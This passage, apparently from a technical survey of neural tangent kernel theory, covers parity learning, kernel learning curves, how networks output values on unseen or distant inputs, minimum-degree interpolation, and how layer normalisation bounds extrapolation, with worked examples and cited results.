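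Abbe and colleagues found that whether a two-layer ReLU network escapes this bound depends on its initial first-layer weights. If the weights are random signs, +1 or −1, gradient descent learns the full parity perfectly in a number of steps polynomial in d. It still learns the full parity if normal noise of size up to order 1/d is added to the signs. With random signs, it also learns parities that leave out a fixed number of bits. If the weights are instead drawn from a normal distribution, the network does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps, for every parity of at least half the bits. This negative result assumes the loss −y f(x) and a little random noise in each gradient step.

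Random signs work because they make each neuron's output correlate with the parity before any training. When every weight is +1 or −1, the sum w·x has d terms, each +1 or −1. The sum determines how many terms are negative, and therefore their product, which is the parity of x up to a sign that depends only on w. The correlation shrinks only as 1/√d. With weights that vary continuously, the sum alone no longer shows how many terms are negative.

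This success does not come from feature learning, because in the theorem for the loss −y f(x) only the output layer trains, so the hidden features and their kernel stay fixed during training. Using sign weights instead of normal ones gives a different output-layer kernel, in which a parity's eigenvalue is the square of the correlation above. For ten bits, the full parity's eigenvalue is only 13 times smaller than a single bit's. The ordering theorem does not apply because it assumes normal weights.

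So the fixed-kernel theory is wrong about sparse parities of low degree and right about dense ones under the usual normal initialisation. Earlier work that Abbe and colleagues cite shows that gradient descent with large batches and limited precision also cannot learn parities in which the numbers of included and omitted bits both grow with d. This holds for any initial weight distribution that is unchanged by permuting the input positions.

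### How wide do practical networks have to be?

The parity networks leave the kernel regime because they are narrow or are trained with large steps. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) asked whether networks of practical size are in the kernel regime to begin with. They used the NTK parametrisation throughout, which should favour the theory.

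Wenger and colleagues' first test concerned natural gradient descent, an optimiser that takes the curvature of the problem into account. A theorem guarantees that it converges quickly if the smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel matrix is positive and the network's gradients stay nearly constant within a certain distance of its starting weights. They expressed the second condition as a number that must be at most ½.

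- A two-layer ReLU network on 16 training points met the first condition from a width of about 500. It still failed the second at a width of 10 million.
- Networks with three and five layers failed by more.
- A ten-layer wide residual network on 400 images from CIFAR-10 failed by many orders of magnitude, and by more still on 2,000 images.

The slow improvement with width fits the known bound for ReLU networks, under which the gradients settle only as N^(−1/6).

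A second test used bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the reward of the action it chose. Some algorithms rely on the kernel regime to decide how much weight to give uncertain actions. For a three-layer network of width 1,024, the recommended weight grew so quickly that the algorithm would have explored forever without using what it had learned. In a simple regression example, a network of width 128 made very different predictions from its infinite-width limit, and making it ten times wider barely reduced the difference.

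These results undermine algorithms whose guarantees assume the kernel regime, but they're weaker evidence about what networks learn. The gradient condition is sufficient but not necessary for fast convergence, and training may never reach the random points at the required distance where Wenger and colleagues tested it. Lee and colleagues' linearised models also closely tracked a real wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that wider networks or other parametrisations may well be easier to describe.

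The kernel is arguably still a good first-order account of simple tasks. It predicted the learnability of parities on eight bits in networks of width 50, a case that no theorem about the kernel regime covers. It also gave the right order of difficulty in the sparse-parity experiments, where parities of higher degree took longer to learn. But it is wrong about how much harder they are, and the error grows with the dimension and with the sparsity of the target. The kernel is therefore a good guide to practical tasks only to the extent that their targets lie mostly in directions it already favours.

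### Learning curves on natural images

That claim can be partly tested on images. *The Eigenlearning Framework* computed the kernel's eigenvalues on about 10,000 images and found that they fall roughly in inverse proportion to rank on CIFAR-10 and slightly faster on MNIST. When two classes were easier to tell apart, more of their labels' squared norm lay in the top eigenfunctions. With these measurements, the formulas predicted test error at every sample size. But the prediction saves no computation, because diagonalising the kernel matrix takes about as much as running kernel regression on the same images.

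The formulas also account for an observation by Nakkiran and colleagues known as the deep bootstrap. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the test error hardly depends on the size of the training set, unless the network has already fitted that set. In kernel regression, stopping after time t acts much like a ridge penalty that keeps κ above about 1/t. This floor determines κ when training is short, so extra data makes no difference, but after long training κ depends on the number of examples and further training has no effect. The curves for a residual network on CIFAR-10 and for kernel regression on MNIST had the same shape, and kernel regression switched from one behaviour to the other where the theory predicted.

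Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, remove the need to diagonalise the kernel. They rotate the inputs to their principal components, the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, and let γᵢ be the variance along the i-th. Their proposed eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in these components. The first Hermite polynomials are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2, where z is a component scaled to variance one. A product with degree αᵢ in component i has approximately the eigenvalue

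λ = c_k γ₁^α₁ γ₂^α₂ ⋯, with k = α₁ + α₂ + ⋯,

where c_k is k! times the kernel's k-th power-series coefficient. Random bit strings scaled to length one have γᵢ = 1/d for every bit, and the formula then gives c_k/d^k, the same value as for parities on long strings.

When the variances are unequal, the number of examples a function needs no longer depends on its degree alone. Suppose one component carries 30% of the total variance and another carries 0.1%. For the bias-free two-layer ReLU kernel, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.95. The quadratic function of the strong component has eigenvalue 0.95 × 0.3² = 0.086, and the linear function of the weak one has eigenvalue 0.001, so the kernel needs far fewer examples for the quadratic function. On such data, the rule of d^k examples for degree k overestimates the number needed for functions of the leading components and underestimates it for functions of the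 weak ones.

Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for normally distributed inputs in two limiting cases of the kernel. For images, they treat it as a conjecture to test. The predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions closely matched the measured ones for several kernels and image datasets. Using only the covariance of the images and the target's Hermite coefficients, they predicted the learning curves of kernel regression on CIFAR-5m (a much larger set of images in the style of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). For polynomial targets on ImageNet, they predicted the actual number of examples needed, including the constant factors that most theory leaves out. For real labels, the method must estimate the Hermite coefficients from labelled images, so it cannot forecast learning curves for a task that has no labelled images.

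They also trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-5m outside the kernel regime, with hidden layers that learned features. These networks learned the Hermite polynomials in the order that the kernel's eigenvalues predict. This is the best support so far for the kernel as a first approximation, because it comes from natural images and networks whose kernel changes. However, the result only concerns the order of learning. The parity results show that a network can follow the predicted order and still need far fewer examples than the kernel.

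## What decides the output on inputs that the training data never cover?

The end-point formula derived earlier splits the output of a wide network trained on squared loss into two parts:

f_∞(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Y + [f_0(x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹f_0(X)].

All networks with the same kernel and training data share the first term, the data part. The bracket is the seed part, which depends on the random initial function f_0 and contains no labels.

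### The two parts on and off the training inputs

At a training input xᵢ, the data part equals yᵢ and the seed part is f_0(xᵢ) − f_0(xᵢ) = 0. At any other input, the seed part is the initial function minus the kernel's reconstruction of it from its values on the training inputs. This difference is zero only where the reconstruction is exact, for example if the network's output starts at zero everywhere.

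Suppose a network is trained on a single input x₁ with label 1, and a new input has cosine 1/3 with x₁. For the two-layer ReLU kernel without biases, the weight on x₁ is 0.706/2 = 0.353, so the data part at the new input is 0.353. If the network initially outputs 0.4 at x₁ and −0.6 at the new input, the seed part is −0.6 − 0.353 × 0.4 = −0.741, and the trained network outputs −0.388 at the new input. If it initially outputs 0.4 and +0.6 instead, the trained output is 0.812. Both trained networks fit the label exactly. At −x₁ the kernel value is zero, so the output there keeps its initial value throughout training.

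### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

The common claim that a network's outputs are arbitrary away from its training data can mean three things, each of which holds only under its own conditions.

A network can reach zero training loss and still take any value at a new input. If we add that input to the training set with an arbitrary label, and the enlarged kernel matrix has no zero eigenvalue, then some function in the kernel's span fits every label, including the new one. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues guarantees that the eigenvalues are positive under the conditions given earlier, which include biases. Without biases, the claim can fail. For example, on three-bit strings with entries ±1, the outputs of a two-layer ReLU network without biases always average to zero when multiplied by x₁x₂x₃, so any seven outputs determine the eighth.

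But gradient descent doesn't pick at random among the functions that fit. In a model that is linear in its parameters, every step is a weighted sum of the gradients ∇f(xᵢ) at the training inputs, and so is the total movement θ_∞ − θ₀. Any other parameters that fit the same labels differ from θ_∞ by a vector at right angles to all those gradients. By Pythagoras's theorem, they lie further from θ₀. Gradient descent thus selects the fitting function nearest its start, where the distance between two functions is the length of the shortest parameter movement from one to the other. In terms of the kernel's eigenfunctions, the squared length of a change Σ gᵢφᵢ is

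Σ gᵢ²/λᵢ,

so a change along an eigenfunction with a small eigenvalue is expensive. This is a theorem for squared loss, a constant kernel, a learning rate below the stability limit and training to convergence. It holds approximately for a finite network that stays close to its linearised version. It doesn't apply to plain cross-entropy loss, where training has no end point.

The third meaning is that the network's initial output is random. In the infinite-width limit, the initial outputs are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance κ if the initial weights are independent and suitably scaled. Unlike the other two sources of arbitrariness, this one is easy to remove, either by subtracting the initial output from the network or by building the network as the difference between two copies that start with the same weights. Only the data part then remains, so the architecture and the training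 data determine the output at every input.

### A worked example with a withheld bit

Suppose a wide two-layer ReLU network without biases trains on three-bit strings whose third bit is always +1. The target is the first bit, x₁, and the network's output starts at zero. On the four training strings, x₁ and x₁x₃ are equal, so a·x₁ + b·x₁x₃ fits perfectly whenever a + b = 1. When the third bit is −1, the same expression equals (a − b)x₁, which can be any multiple of x₁.

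The selected function minimises a²/μ₁ + b²/μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the eigenvalues that the kernel has for parities of degree 1 and 2 on the full cube. (Including any other parities would only add to the cost.) Shifting a little weight from b to a changes the cost at the rate 2a/μ₁ − 2b/μ₂, which is zero when a : b = μ₁ : μ₂. With μ₁ = 0.333 and μ₂ = 0.157, the network learns

0.68·x₁ + 0.32·x₁x₃,

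so it outputs 0.36·x₁ when the third bit is −1.

The end-point formula gives the same answer directly. On the training strings, the labels are an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue 2 + 0.706 − 0.706 − 0.039 = 1.961, so each coefficient is ±1/1.961 = ±0.510. The string (1, 1, −1) has kernel values 0.706, 0.039, 0.039 and 0 with the four training strings, so the prediction is 0.510 × (0.706 + 0.039 − 0.039) = 0.36.

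With the usual random start, the seed part can outweigh this. If the initial output has variance 1 on every string, the seed part has a standard deviation of 0.87 on the four unseen strings. For about a third of random starts, the trained network's output on a given unseen string then has the opposite sign to x₁.

The same rule applies to other targets. If the target is a parity of degree k that does not include the frozen bit, the output on the unseen side is the target times (μ_k − μ_(k+1))/(μ_k + μ_(k+1)). The table gives this factor for the three kernels whose three-bit eigenvalues were worked out earlier.

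| Target | One hidden layer, no biases | One hidden layer, trained biases | Two hidden layers, no biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| x₁ | 0.36·x₁ | 0.51·x₁ | 0.30·x₁ |
| x₁x₂ | 1.00·x₁x₂ | 0.56·x₁x₂ | 0.43·x₁x₂ |

All three networks have the same outputs on the training strings, so nothing in the training loss distinguishes them.

As the strings get longer, the learned function gets closer to the lower-degree answer, because μ_k shrinks as 1/d^k and the ratio μ₂/μ₁ therefore shrinks as 1/d. With 15 bits, the bias-free two-layer network learns about 0.94·x₁ + 0.06·x₁x₃. With 128 bits, it learns about 0.993·x₁ + 0.007·x₁x₃, so it outputs 0.985·x₁ when the third bit is −1, almost the same as the x₁ it outputs when that bit is 1.

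This trend requires the lower-degree eigenvalue to be positive, but the bias-free two-layer kernel has μ₃ = 0. If the target is x₁x₂x₄ and the third bit is always +1 in training, the network can fit the labels only with the degree-4 parity x₁x₂x₃x₄. On strings whose third bit is −1, it therefore outputs −x₁x₂x₄, at any string length. Yang and Salman's ordering theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to comparisons between two odd degrees or two even degrees.

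### Withheld bits and Boolean influence

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of gap, which they called "canonical holdout", in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*. One bit, x_k, is fixed at +1 during training while the others are random, and at test time all the bits are random. They hypothesised that gradient descent on common architectures fits the data with the lowest-degree parities available, which amounts to replacing x_k by 1 in the target's expansion.

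Under that hypothesis the test error has a simple form. Every parity χ_S that contains bit k turns into the same product without x_k, so the error it contributes is f̂(S)(x_k − 1) times that product. The square of x_k − 1 is 0 or 4 with equal probability and averages 2. Half the mean squared error is therefore

Inf_k(f) = Σ f̂(S)², summed over all S that contain k.

This sum is the Boolean influence of bit k. For a target with values ±1, it is the probability that flipping bit k changes the target's value.

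An example is a "pointer" task on four bits, in which the first bit selects which pair of neighbouring bits to multiply. The target is x₂x₃ when x₁ = +1 and x₃x₄ when x₁ = −1. If x₂ is always +1 in training, the lowest-degree fit is x₃ when x₁ = +1 and x₃x₄ when x₁ = −1. On the unseen strings, where x₂ = −1, this fit is right when x₁ = −1 and wrong when x₁ = +1. Its error on those strings is therefore ½, which equals the influence of x₂.

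Outputting zero on every unseen string would do better, with an error of ¼. That function also fits the training data, and it is the fit with the smallest sum of squared Fourier coefficients. A preference for low degree can therefore be worse than no preference about degree. Abbe and colleagues point out that a preference for short descriptions might do better still, because "multiply the selected pair" is a more uniform rule than one that multiplies two bits in one case and copies a single bit in the other.

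The evidence for the hypothesis is proofs for linear models and experiments on fully connected networks and Transformers, whose errors followed the influence quite closely. The kernel explains why a wide network should behave this way on long strings. Each coefficient splits between two neighbouring degrees, and the lower degree usually gets nearly all of it.

### The lowest-degree interpolator

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea from a single frozen bit to any set of withheld combinations of a few bits. Its min-degree interpolator is the function that fits the training data with the least squared weight on the highest degree. If several functions tie, the one with the least squared weight on the next degree down is chosen, and so on. Exactly one function meets these conditions.

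For instance, let the target be the majority of three bits, and suppose that the first two bits are never both −1 in training. The product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is then zero on every training string, so adding any multiple of it leaves the training loss unchanged. Adding ½x₃(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) cancels the degree-3 term and gives

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

The majority is −1 on both unseen strings. The interpolator outputs 1 when x₃ = +1, which has the wrong sign, and −3 when x₃ = −1, which is far outside the range of the labels.

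Abbe and colleagues prove that a random features model, a two-layer network that trains only its output layer, learns this function in the limit of long strings. At large width, the model's kernel is κ. The theorem requires a target that depends on a fixed number of bits, output weights that start at zero, and an activation function whose Hermite coefficients are all nonzero up to the relevant degree. The mechanism is the same as in the three-bit example. The penalty on the coefficient of a degree-k parity grows as d^k, so as d grows, reducing the weight on the highest degree takes priority over everything else.

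They also prove a version for two kinds of linear network that leave the kernel regime. For these networks, the training data leave undetermined only how much of the constant term goes to the frozen bit's coefficient. If training starts from very small weights, the output bias fits the constant first, because its gradient starts at a normal size while all the others start tiny. The frozen bit's coefficient then stays close to zero. The proof covers networks of depth two or more with one weight per input in each layer, and fully connected networks of depth two whose output weights start larger than their input weights. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper fully connected networks.

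The experiments used strings of 15 bits and trained on every string outside the withheld set. Abbe and colleagues measured the Fourier coefficients of the learned function and averaged them over ten runs. The three tests were:

- The target x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀, with all strings for which x₀x₁x₂ = −1 withheld. On the remaining strings each product equals the third bit, so the min-degree interpolator is x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁.
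- The target x₀x₁, with all strings for which both bits are −1 withheld. The interpolator is x₀ + x₁ − 1, which equals −3 on the withheld strings, where the target is +1.
- The sum of all 15 products of three consecutive bits, with the strings that begin with three −1s withheld. The target is unchanged when the bits shift round in a circle, but its interpolator is not, so this tests whether a network prefers symmetry to low degree.

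A random features model and a Transformer learned functions very close to the interpolator in all three tests. The random features model kept small coefficients on the higher-degree terms, as expected at d = 15. The NTK of the bias-free two-layer ReLU network outputs about −2.5 instead of −3 in the second test.

The Transformer result is more surprising because no theorem covers it. However, averaging over ten runs hides differences between random initializations, so these coefficients describe the runs' shared tendency better than they describe what any one Transformer does on withheld strings.

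Low-degree interpolation can also produce very large errors. If training includes only strings with at most r entries equal to −1, exactly one function of degree r or less fits the data. For the parity of k bits, Abbe and colleagues prove that this function's mean squared error over the whole cube exceeds the square of the binomial coefficient C(k − 1, r). With k = 15 and r = 10, that is 1,001², or about a million, although the labels are only ±1. They suggest this explains why networks trained on short problems fail on longer ones, where length is the number of −1s. When they trained fully connected networks on 15-bit parity, reducing r shrank the coefficient of the full parity and increased the coefficients of low-degree terms.

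### Where the low-degree preference weakens

ReLU is the most important exception among activation functions. In the random features model of Abbe and colleagues, the biases have the same variance as the weights, so a frozen bit is indistinguishable from the bias during training. ReLU features without biases have no component of degree 3 or 5, so the model can fit a degree-3 target that leaves out the frozen bit only by multiplying it by either the frozen bit or the bias input. By symmetry, it uses both equally. The learned function is therefore half the target plus half the target times the frozen bit, and this sum is zero on every unseen string, however long the strings are. The preference for lower degree therefore disappears for these degree-3 targets, though it remains for targets of degree 1 or 2.

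A fully connected network with four hidden layers and a two-layer network in the mean-field parametrisation followed the low-degree pattern less closely. The mean-field parametrisation multiplies the sum over neurons by 1/N instead of 1/√N, which forces the hidden weights to move substantially. Abbe and colleagues report that these two networks can leave more weight on high-degree terms, and that very large learning rates have the same effect. In both cases the hidden features move further than the kernel regime allows. The low-degree bias can also weaken when the target depends on many bits, or when the Transformer uses causal attention, in which each position has access only to earlier ones.

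How the inputs are encoded also matters. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) studied inputs with more than two possible values. Random features models still learn the min-degree interpolator of a sparse target if the values are evenly spaced points on the complex unit circle, but both they and Transformers may not learn it if the values are plain integers. The researchers conclude that the Boolean cube is a special case in which an unusually simple rule describes extrapolation.

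### An error formula for a shifted test distribution

In the cases so far, the training data covered a string either completely or not at all. In practice, a test distribution often overlaps with the training distribution but weights the inputs differently. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives a formula for the expected error in this case. The formula is for kernel regression, so it describes only the data part.

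Let φᵢ be the kernel's eigenfunctions under the training distribution, scaled so that each has average square 1 there. Their overlap matrix is

Oᵢⱼ = E[φᵢ(x) φⱼ(x)], with x drawn from the test distribution.

If the training and test distributions are the same, O is the identity matrix. A diagonal entry above 1 means an eigenfunction takes larger values on the test inputs than on the training inputs. A nonzero entry off the diagonal means two eigenfunctions that are uncorrelated on the training inputs are correlated on the test inputs.

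Write the target as Σ vᵢφᵢ and let Lᵢ be the learnability of φᵢ from n examples, as defined earlier. The average prediction falls short of the target by eᵢ = (1 − Lᵢ)vᵢ along each eigenfunction. In these terms, the formula of Canatar and colleagues for the expected squared error against the noise-free target is

Σᵢⱼ eᵢ Oᵢⱼ eⱼ + [Σ Oᵢᵢ Lᵢ² / (n − Σ Lᵢ²)] × [Σ eᵢ² + ε²],

where ε² is the variance of the label noise. The first term is the squared error of the average prediction, measured on the test distribution. The second comes from the variation between training sets, and it grows if the functions that the network has learned take large values on the test inputs. Learnability depends only on the training distribution, so the test distribution enters only through O.

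A shift can reduce the error because errors along different eigenfunctions can cancel. Suppose that training uses uniformly random bit strings and leaves an error of 0.2 along x₁ and −0.4 along x₁x₃. Every parity squares to 1 on every string, so the diagonal of O is 1 and no shift changes the second term of the formula. The first term is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 on uniform test strings. If the third bit is always +1 at test time, x₁x₃ equals x₁ and the first term falls to (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04. If the third bit is always −1, x₁x₃ equals −x₁ and the term rises to (0.2 + 0.4)² = 0.36.

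Canatar and colleagues demonstrated both effects on 1,000 MNIST images of eights and nines. They adjusted the weight of each image in the test distribution, using gradient descent on the formula to find weights that lower the error and gradient ascent to find weights that raise it. NTK regression and trained ReLU networks of width 2,000 both closely followed the predicted learning curves.

They also fixed a uniform test distribution and optimised the training distribution instead. With 30 training examples, the best distribution favoured typical-looking digits near the centre of their class and gave lower error than uniform sampling. However, a distribution that is best for few examples could be worse for many.

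These are strong tests of the formula, but only for mild shifts. The test distributions reweighted images that could all have appeared in training, and none added a region without training data. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, and Canatar and colleagues say the theory applies to neural networks only in the kernel regime.

A linear example shows how much error remains on inputs that training never covers. The target depends on several input coordinates, some of which are zero in every training example. Once the other coordinates are fully learned, the remaining error is the test variance times the sum of the squared target coefficients on the missing coordinates. More such examples do not reduce it. The three-bit example behaves the same way. With the third bit fixed at +1 in training, the squared error stays at (1 − 0.36)² = 0.41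 on the unseen strings, or 0.205 on average over the whole cube.

Varying only some coordinates in the training inputs can still help when data are scarce. In one simulation, a target on 120 coordinates had large coefficients on 40 of them and small ones on another 20. With fewer than 60 examples, training on inputs that varied only in the 40 important coordinates gave lower error than varying all 60. The other 20 carried only about 0.5% of the target's squared coefficients, and fitting them would have used up examples.

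### Withheld digits when the kernel changes

The split into a data part and a seed part assumes a constant kernel. If the kernel moves, part of the argument survives in a formula that Domingos published in 2020. Integrating the training equation over time gives, for gradient flow on any differentiable network,

f_T(x) = f_0(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Θ_t(x, xᵢ) ℓ′ᵢ(t) dt,

where Θ_t is the empirical NTK at time t, ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output, and the integral runs from 0 to T. If the kernel values between x and all the training inputs stay near zero throughout, the output at x stays near f_0(x). But the labels and the random start no longer contribute separately, because both influence the path of Θ_t.

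Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the formula to training on random batches and to optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the gradient in each direction. They also examined the gradients of a network trained only on handwritten digits 0 to 4. After 200 passes through the data, the gradient vectors ∇f(x; θ), mapped to two dimensions, formed a separate cluster for each of the five training digits but no distinct clusters for the withheld digits 5 to 9. When a network trained on digits was given the letters M, N, U, V and A, the normalised kernel values between letters and digits were uniformly low, with no pattern by class.

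These observations fit the formula, but they are weak evidence about the network's outputs. A two-dimensional map can distort distances between vectors with thousands of entries, and the letter comparison used only ten images per class. The missing clusters are also unsurprising, since no training label distinguished a 5 from a 6. Low kernel values imply that training examples have little influence on the network's output for an unfamiliar image, so that output depends mainly on what it was before training.

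A smaller experiment by Guo and colleagues directly shows the seed part of a finite network's output, which comes from its initial values. They fitted the line y = 2x + 1 on inputs from 0 to 1.98, using six ReLU neurons of the form a·max(0, x − b). When every threshold b started at 1, all six neurons received gradients and the test error fell steadily. When one threshold started at 2, just beyond the last training input, that neuron was inactive on all the training data. Its gradient was always zero, so it kept its initial values of a and b. For x above 2, it added a·(x − 2) to the output, with a slope a that no training example had influenced, and the test error stayed higher.

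## What does a trained network output very far from its data?

The NTK of a plain ReLU network grows with the length of the input, and far from the data the trained output usually grows with it. The common answer, that the output returns to whatever the network computed before training, is correct for a kernel that decays with distance, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−|x − x′|²/2). Far from the data, every entry of Θ(x, X) is then close to zero, so the end-point formula leaves only the initial output f_0(x), which averages zero over random starts.

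### Why ReLU outputs grow

Take a two-layer ReLU network without biases. For any c > 0, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), so multiplying the input by c multiplies every hidden activation by c, and therefore

f(cx; θ) = c f(x; θ).

This holds for any parameters θ, so it holds at any width and before, during and after training. The data part and the seed part are both multiplied by c, and so is the standard deviation of the output over random starts. In the earlier example with a single training input of length one and label 1, consider a new input of length one whose cosine with the training input is 1/3. The trained output there averages 0.353, with a standard deviation of 0.88. For an input ten times as long in the same direction, the average is 3.53 and the standard deviation is 8.8. Detectors that use disagreement between networks to find outliers depend on this growth.

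Biases act as an extra input fixed at 1, so with them the scaling is no longer exact. A distant point tv in direction v becomes (tv, 1) = t·(v, 1/t), and as t grows the output approaches t times a fixed number, plus a constant.

The table shows a one-dimensional case with a single training example, x = 1, whose label is 1. The ReLU column gives the average output of a wide two-layer network whose hidden biases start with the same variance as its weights.

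| Input x | Gaussian kernel | ReLU NTK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 5.02 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 45.9 |

In the other direction, the ReLU network's average output at x = −100 is −4.5, although the only label it trained on is positive.

### Linear extrapolation

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that this pattern is general. Their theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network trained on squared loss in the kernel regime. For every direction v there is a slope β_v such that

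f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v h as t → ∞, for any h > 0.

The average slope over the interval comes within ε of β_v once t is of order 1/ε. Both β_v and the constant in this rate depend on the training data and on the direction v, so the network's output can rise in one direction and fall in another.

Any finite ReLU network is piecewise linear and so eventually becomes linear along every ray. The theorem also gives a rate, and the positions of the kinks, where neurons switch on or off, help explain it. Along a ray in direction v, a neuron with weights w and bias b switches at t = −b/(w·v). If w·v and b are independent standard normal numbers, only about 1/(πt) of the neurons switch beyond distance t, which is 3% for t = 10 and 0.3% for t = 100. In the kernel regime, training barely moves the weights, so the switching points stay roughly where they started and few neurons bend the function at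 large t.

In experiments, the output became linear much closer to the data than this asymptotic argument requires. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range and always obtained an R² above 0.99, where R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the line accounts for and 1 is a perfect fit. This held across various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, including settings that the theorem does not cover.

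A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate correctly only if the target is nearly linear along each ray from the origin. Networks trained on a quadratic function, a sum of cosines or a sum of square roots had large errors outside the training range. Networks trained on linear targets did well. With suitable settings, so did networks trained on the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which has kinks at the coordinate planes but is linear along every ray.

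### When linear extrapolation is correct

A network extrapolates a linear target correctly only if its training data determine the slope in every direction. Xu and colleagues prove that a two-layer network learns the target β·x exactly, at all inputs, if its training inputs include d mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives.

When the training set consists of only these 2d inputs and the network has no biases, the result follows from symmetry. Negating every input swaps the training examples in pairs and reverses all the labels, so the data part must be odd, meaning f(−x) = −f(x). The odd part of a bias-free two-layer ReLU network is linear, and a linear function that matches the target on d perpendicular vectors matches it everywhere. With biases, the odd part need not be linear. If the network in the table trains on x = 1 and x = −1 with labels 1 and −1, its average output at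 x = 10 is 6.4 instead of 10.

The second theorem replaces the hand-picked inputs with a condition on the training distribution, whose support must contain a connected region that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. As the number of examples grows, the learned function then converges to the linear target. Without biases, this happens because once the network is right at one point on a ray, scaling makes it right along the whole ray.

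Their experiments agreed, with small errors on linear targets when the training inputs covered all directions and much larger errors when some coordinates were always negative or one coordinate never changed. The constant coordinate is the continuous counterpart of the frozen bit in the earlier Boolean examples. Xu and colleagues connect this to spurious correlations. If every photograph of a camel shows a desert, the training set lacks the combinations needed to distinguish the animal from the background.

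Networks with other activation functions extrapolate in shapes that depend on the activation. A two-layer network with activation z² extrapolated quadratic targets well, but a four-layer one did not, because its extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree. Networks with the S-shaped activation tanh extrapolated a tanh target when the training range was wide enough, but they did not extrapolate other functions.

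A designer can also build the nonlinear step into the architecture, so that the trained parts only have to learn a linear function. Shortest-path algorithms, for instance, repeatedly add distances and take a minimum. A graph neural network, which passes values between connected nodes, can compute the minimum as a fixed operation and learn only the addition. Xu and colleagues found that networks designed this way predicted well on graphs with sizes and edge weights outside the training range.

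### Near the origin, with the data far away

For this kernel, being far from the data is different from being far from the origin. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) reverses the setting of Xu and colleagues by moving the training inputs infinitely far away in one direction and evaluating the network near the origin. According to Kim's theorem, a wide two-layer ReLU network with biases learns a function that is quadratic there.

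The case of a single distant training example, in one dimension, is easy to check. Let s be the position measured from the origin towards the example. In the limit, the kernel makes the average output proportional to

1/π + s + (2/π) s·arctan(s).

Near the origin, s·arctan(s) is s² − s⁴/3 + …, so the function curves quadratically and has no cubic term. But its fourth derivative is not zero, which contradicts the theorem as stated. The proof differentiates with respect to a neuron's bias but omits the derivatives of the bias's normal density, which first contribute at fourth order. The s² term alone is a good approximation close to the origin, but it is about 8% too large at s = 0.5 and 27% too large at s = 1.

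With several examples, all entries of the kernel matrix approach the same value, so the limiting matrix has no inverse. Kim adds a small multiple of the identity to make it invertible, but the result then depends on how fast that multiple shrinks compared with how fast the data recede. The paper contains no experiments.

The result is still compatible with linear extrapolation. Most neurons switch on or off within a distance of about one from the origin, so a ReLU network can bend most in that region, wherever its training data lie.

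### Layer normalisation bounds the output

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) extends the growth result to deeper networks and more activation functions. It covers infinitely wide, fully connected networks whose activation satisfies σ(cz) = c^p σ(z) for every c > 0, with p above ½ (ReLU has p = 1). For any such architecture without layer normalisation, the paper proves that some finite training set makes the average trained output unbounded over the input space. The proof uses training inputs whose pairwise cosines are all positive. The kernel values between a distant input and the training inputs then all grow together, and for at least one direction in the training set the growing terms do not cancel.

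Layer normalisation is an operation that many modern networks, including most Transformers, already contain. For each input separately, it subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation:

z̃ⱼ = (zⱼ − mean(z)) / sd(z).

If the input becomes ten times longer, the values z and their standard deviation both grow about tenfold, so their ratio hardly changes.

When the normalisation follows the first linear layer, the infinite-width NTK depends on two inputs only through

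S(x, x′) = (x·x′/d + b²) / √[(|x|²/d + b²)(|x′|²/d + b²)],

where d is the input dimension and b sets the size of the biases. This is the cosine between the inputs after each has gained an extra entry for the bias, so it never exceeds 1. Θ(x, x) then has the same value C at every input. When the normalisation comes later in the network, Θ(x, x) can vary but still has an upper limit C. Along any ray, S approaches a limit that depends only on the direction, so the average output levels off. Adding layer normalisation to the one-example network in the table gives outputs of 0.83 at x = 3 and 0.71 at x = 10, and the output settles at 0.64.

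A bounded kernel gives a bounded average output for any training set. The proof takes four steps:

1. Averaging over random starts removes the seed part, which leaves E f(x) = Θ(x, X)H⁻¹Y.
2. Write the kernel as an inner product of features, Θ(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). Then E f(x) = φ(x)·w, where w = Σᵢ (H⁻¹Y)ᵢ φ(xᵢ).
3. The squared length of w is YᵀH⁻¹Y. This is at most |Y|²/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H, and |Y|² is at most n·max|y|².
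4. The length of φ(x) is √Θ(x, x), which is at most √C. An inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so

|E f(x)| ≤ √(C n/λ_min) · max|y|.

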